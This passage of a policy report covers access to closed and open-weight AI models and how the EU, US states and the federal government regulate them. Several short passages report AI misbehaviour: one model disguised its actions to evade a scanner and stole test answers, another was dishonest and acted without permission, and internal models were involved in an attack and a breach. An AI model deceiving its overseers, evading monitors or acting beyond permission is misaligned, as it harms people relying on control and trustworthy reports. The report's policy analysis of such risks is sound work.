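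The two papers define "white-box" access differently. Hurel and colleagues include the weights, the training data and the development documents. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model separately, and they allow for white-box access through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A company could therefore promise white-box access and deliver much less than the evaluator expected. The first step in Hurel and colleagues' plan for the field is to establish common terms.

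The UK's AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so access for outside evaluators has a longer record than most forms of access. But evaluators can usually only report a problem, and the developer decides what to do about it. Companies can also be vague about their own tests. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, but METR had little means of checking this.

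### A public service with limits

Most people use closed models through a paid service. The developer can filter requests, monitor accounts and withdraw a faulty version, and usage limits slow down anyone who depends on repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues' estimate for gpt-oss is 367 attempts per hacking puzzle. With a quota of 50 attempts a week, that would take more than seven weeks on one account, though an attacker with eight accounts could finish within a week.

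Eight accounts are not hard to get, so quotas by themselves are weak protection. Quotas also hinder honest testers. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards on the commercial product can hide what a model can do, and that rate limits may prevent testers from doing enough runs for a statistically meaningful result.

### Publishing the weights later

A developer can sell access to a model first and publish its weights later. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watching for misuse before it published the largest. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after launching the model. Chinese developers have recently waited much less time, two weeks for GLM-5.3 and twelve days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

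A developer that delays publishing a model's weights keeps all the controls of a paid service in the meantime. The delay stops helping once another open model reaches the same level. If that happens after five months, publishing after a year adds little risk but also gives users no new ability.

A year-old model would still be useful to anyone who needs to repeat an experiment on that exact version. Developers could meet this need at a modest commercial cost by publishing the weights of closed models when they retire them, although they would still have to consider whether a model's skills were dangerous without its safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This allows the company to publish them later but doesn't commit it to doing so.

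### What could a university group get?

A group of mathematicians might want a model to work on an unfinished proof for three days without any rival seeing the draft, and might expect to repeat the run a year later when referees ask questions.

If the best model is internal, the group can only give its problem to the company. The company's staff would run the model, see the group's idea and probably decide how to announce the result. The existing vetted programmes select people who defend software. No such programme exists for mathematicians, though a developer could easily set one up, and that would partly meet AGMAI's request. Evaluator access is meant for testing models, and its confidentiality terms could prevent the group from publishing.

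The remaining option is the public service. At 50 tokens a second, a three-day run produces 13 million tokens, which cost $130 to $260 at the prices of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, excluding charges for rereading earlier text. That cost is manageable, but protecting the draft is harder. The developer can promise by contract not to keep the text, but a monitor that checks a whole run for trouble has to read all of it. The developer could let only an automatic monitor see the text, delete everything at the end, and have a person look only if the monitor raises an alarm. Even then, an employee of a possible rival would see the draft after a false alarm.

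Secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, might eventually solve this. An enclave could in principle hide the weights from the university and the draft from the developer, but the monitor would have to run inside it too. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

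If the rival the group fears is the developer itself, the safest choice today is to run an open model on rented GPUs. Renting eight B300s for three days costs about $6,250, at least 24 times the price of running the same single chain through a paid service. For that money, the group could run many chains at once. It could also rent the GPUs again a year later and load the same model.

### Europe: lighter duties that end at systemic risk

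The European Union's AI Act requires developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, since publishing the weights and architecture already provides much of the same information.

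The Act uses "open source" loosely, since a developer can keep the training data private and still qualify, but it is stricter about licences. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate agreement for commercial use or above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets this condition, but the licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open probably don't, because both require separate agreements from large businesses.

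The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk, meaning one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU, because publishing the weights doesn't make a model less dangerous. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The developer then has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from attack. A recital of the Act says that measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out after an open release. Some of the duties are hard to meet once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer protect the files from theft and can't directly see incidents on other people's machines.

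The best open models are close to the threshold. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the threshold, and the Act also counts computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, and the much smaller Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion. The exemption therefore mainly helps smaller models.

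A model that a company uses only for its own research can stay outside these duties until the company sells it or builds a product on it.

### California and New York: reports on internal use

State legislators have paid more attention to internal models. In July 2025, when both laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as part of a shift from liability towards transparency, made partly in response to the controversy over an earlier Californian bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

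California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and the chance that a model evades oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't require them to get permission before using or releasing a model.

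Developers must also report critical safety incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, under the state laws, these include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls. OpenAI's unit-distance model came close to this when it disguised its actions until a scanner missed them. But SB 53 also requires the episode to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and stealing the answers to a test problem probably doesn't show that.

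The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York amended the act to follow California's law closely, including on internal use. But the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

Neither law covers most open-weight models. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model took about a tenth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Kimi K3 would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to cross it.

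### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concentrates on hacking. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with the government. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

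A test of hacking skill wouldn't necessarily detect the faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't always honest about its actions and went ahead without permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety to security. It also covers earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal agency access to major new models before and after release.

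On 4 August, officials previewed the framework to AI companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models were exempt, though *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) added that officials were still considering whether to include them. An exemption spares small developers a burden, but it doesn't match the risk well. The government can ask a closed developer to fix a fault months after release, but with open weights, a warning could change what attackers get only in the 30 days before publication.

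The voluntary approach has since become stricter. The White House task force on advanced AI has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The summer argument over a ban

The administration also considered acting against open weights directly. On 14 July, a senior official did not rule out further executive action on Chinese open-source models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). The launch of Kimi K3 that month renewed interest in the idea. By 20 July, officials were reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models over cybersecurity concerns, according to Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026).

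The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report.

Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions. The version Microsoft (2026) published compares open weights to open-source software, which gave generations of American engineers a shared base to build on. It argues that a strong open ecosystem matters more than any single frontier model. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence, and Anthropic didn't sign.

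Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open models get harder to control as they improve, because nobody can revoke or update published weights. But Anthropic also opposed a blanket ban and, like Nvidia, asked regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Anthropic has a commercial interest in closed models, but Nvidia has one in open models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out, so Anthropic's interest doesn't settle who is right.

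The administration backed off. It defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model through distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could allow action against Chinese companies without broad limits on open models. Officials turned to helping American models instead, according to The Decoder. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to go further and make safer open models a national priority. Nobody had banned open weights by early December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to them, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

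### Could a ban work?

Whether a ban on open weights would work depends on what the government bans. It could stop American companies from publishing weights, because it knows who they are, though the companies might sue. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about encryption software that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less clear whether that protection extends to model weights, which are files of numbers that nobody can read.

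Stopping American clouds from hosting Chinese models would affect most customers, since few have a server that can run Kimi. It would affect criminals less, because they can rent GPUs abroad or use stolen ones. Stopping people from keeping files they have already downloaded is nearly impossible, since a leading open model fits on one hard drive.

Export controls have a similar limit. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they release the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the strongest closed models' weights. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

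An American ban would not bind Chinese developers at home. China's government has so far encouraged open release. It supported open-source cooperation in its July 2025 plan for global AI governance, and backed open-source communities in an August 2025 national plan for spreading AI through the economy. A Chinese safety framework from September 2025 warns, though, that criminals could adapt open models. Zhipu and Moonshot have both published strong models since August 2026, so Beijing had not stopped publication as of those releases.

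### Three bills and downloadable weights

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| Bill | Who tests the model | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
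| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the government limit how fast abilities grow. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act had several Republican backers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure, according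 to Policy Gradients.

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's approval system would in effect formalise what the administration already does, although Order 14409 disclaims any compulsory licensing.

Approving downloadable weights before release means approving every later use of them, including by people who remove the safeguards, whereas a regulator can approve a closed service, watch it for six months and change its mind. The regulator would therefore have to judge the worst version of the open model that others could make, and leave a margin for future improvements in tools and training. That margin might have to be wide, given how much Zhipu improved GLM-5.2's hacking skills in about two months. A cautious regulator could refuse every strong open model even if nobody had voted for a ban.

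Liability could also discourage developers from publishing weights, because they may be unable to estimate the risk. If a stranger retrains a published model and it damages a hospital's computers, a court would have to decide whether the original developer is responsible for an action it could not see or stop. The risk depends largely on how a final law defines release and whom it covers. FPF notes that an earlier federal draft applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million, which would have exempted most universities and charities.

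The rules would also affect developers unevenly. Amazon and Meta would have to apply before publishing a covered model, while Moonshot could upload its models in China without applying. The regulator could still forbid American hosts to offer Moonshot's models. The result might be fewer American open models and more use of Chinese ones on private servers, where nobody monitors them.

### Do rules about release miss the strongest models?

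A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover models that developers never release. These are often the strongest models, and they can do harm without any customers. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. Requiring approval before release could also widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to the public. If a review takes three months, the public waits three more months while the company keeps using the model for its own research.

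Defenders of release rules can reply that release multiplies the number of possible attackers. A company can watch a few thousand employees, but nobody can watch everyone who downloads the weights. Release is also easy to see, so a regulator can tell whether a company has complied. Internal use stays hidden unless the company reports it, an employee speaks up or an inspector visits.

Both arguments are sound but concern different dangers. Misuse by outsiders begins when a model is released, while a model that escapes its developer's control can cause damage long before then.

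SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly fill the gap by requiring reports on internal risk, but a quarterly summary wouldn't stop an attack in progress. The SAFE AI Act goes further by requiring tests before internal use. Based on OpenAI's own procedure, internal use could be defined as starting when a model leaves isolation and gets access to the internet and the company's systems. That definition would address developers' possible objection that the start is hard to date because a model changes constantly during training.

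Even that line would have missed the two incidents that led OpenAI to pause its training: the July attack during testing and the September breach during training. To prevent such cases, a rule would have to cover training, for example by requiring that, before a large run starts, developers have a tested way to contain the model and shut it down. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force.
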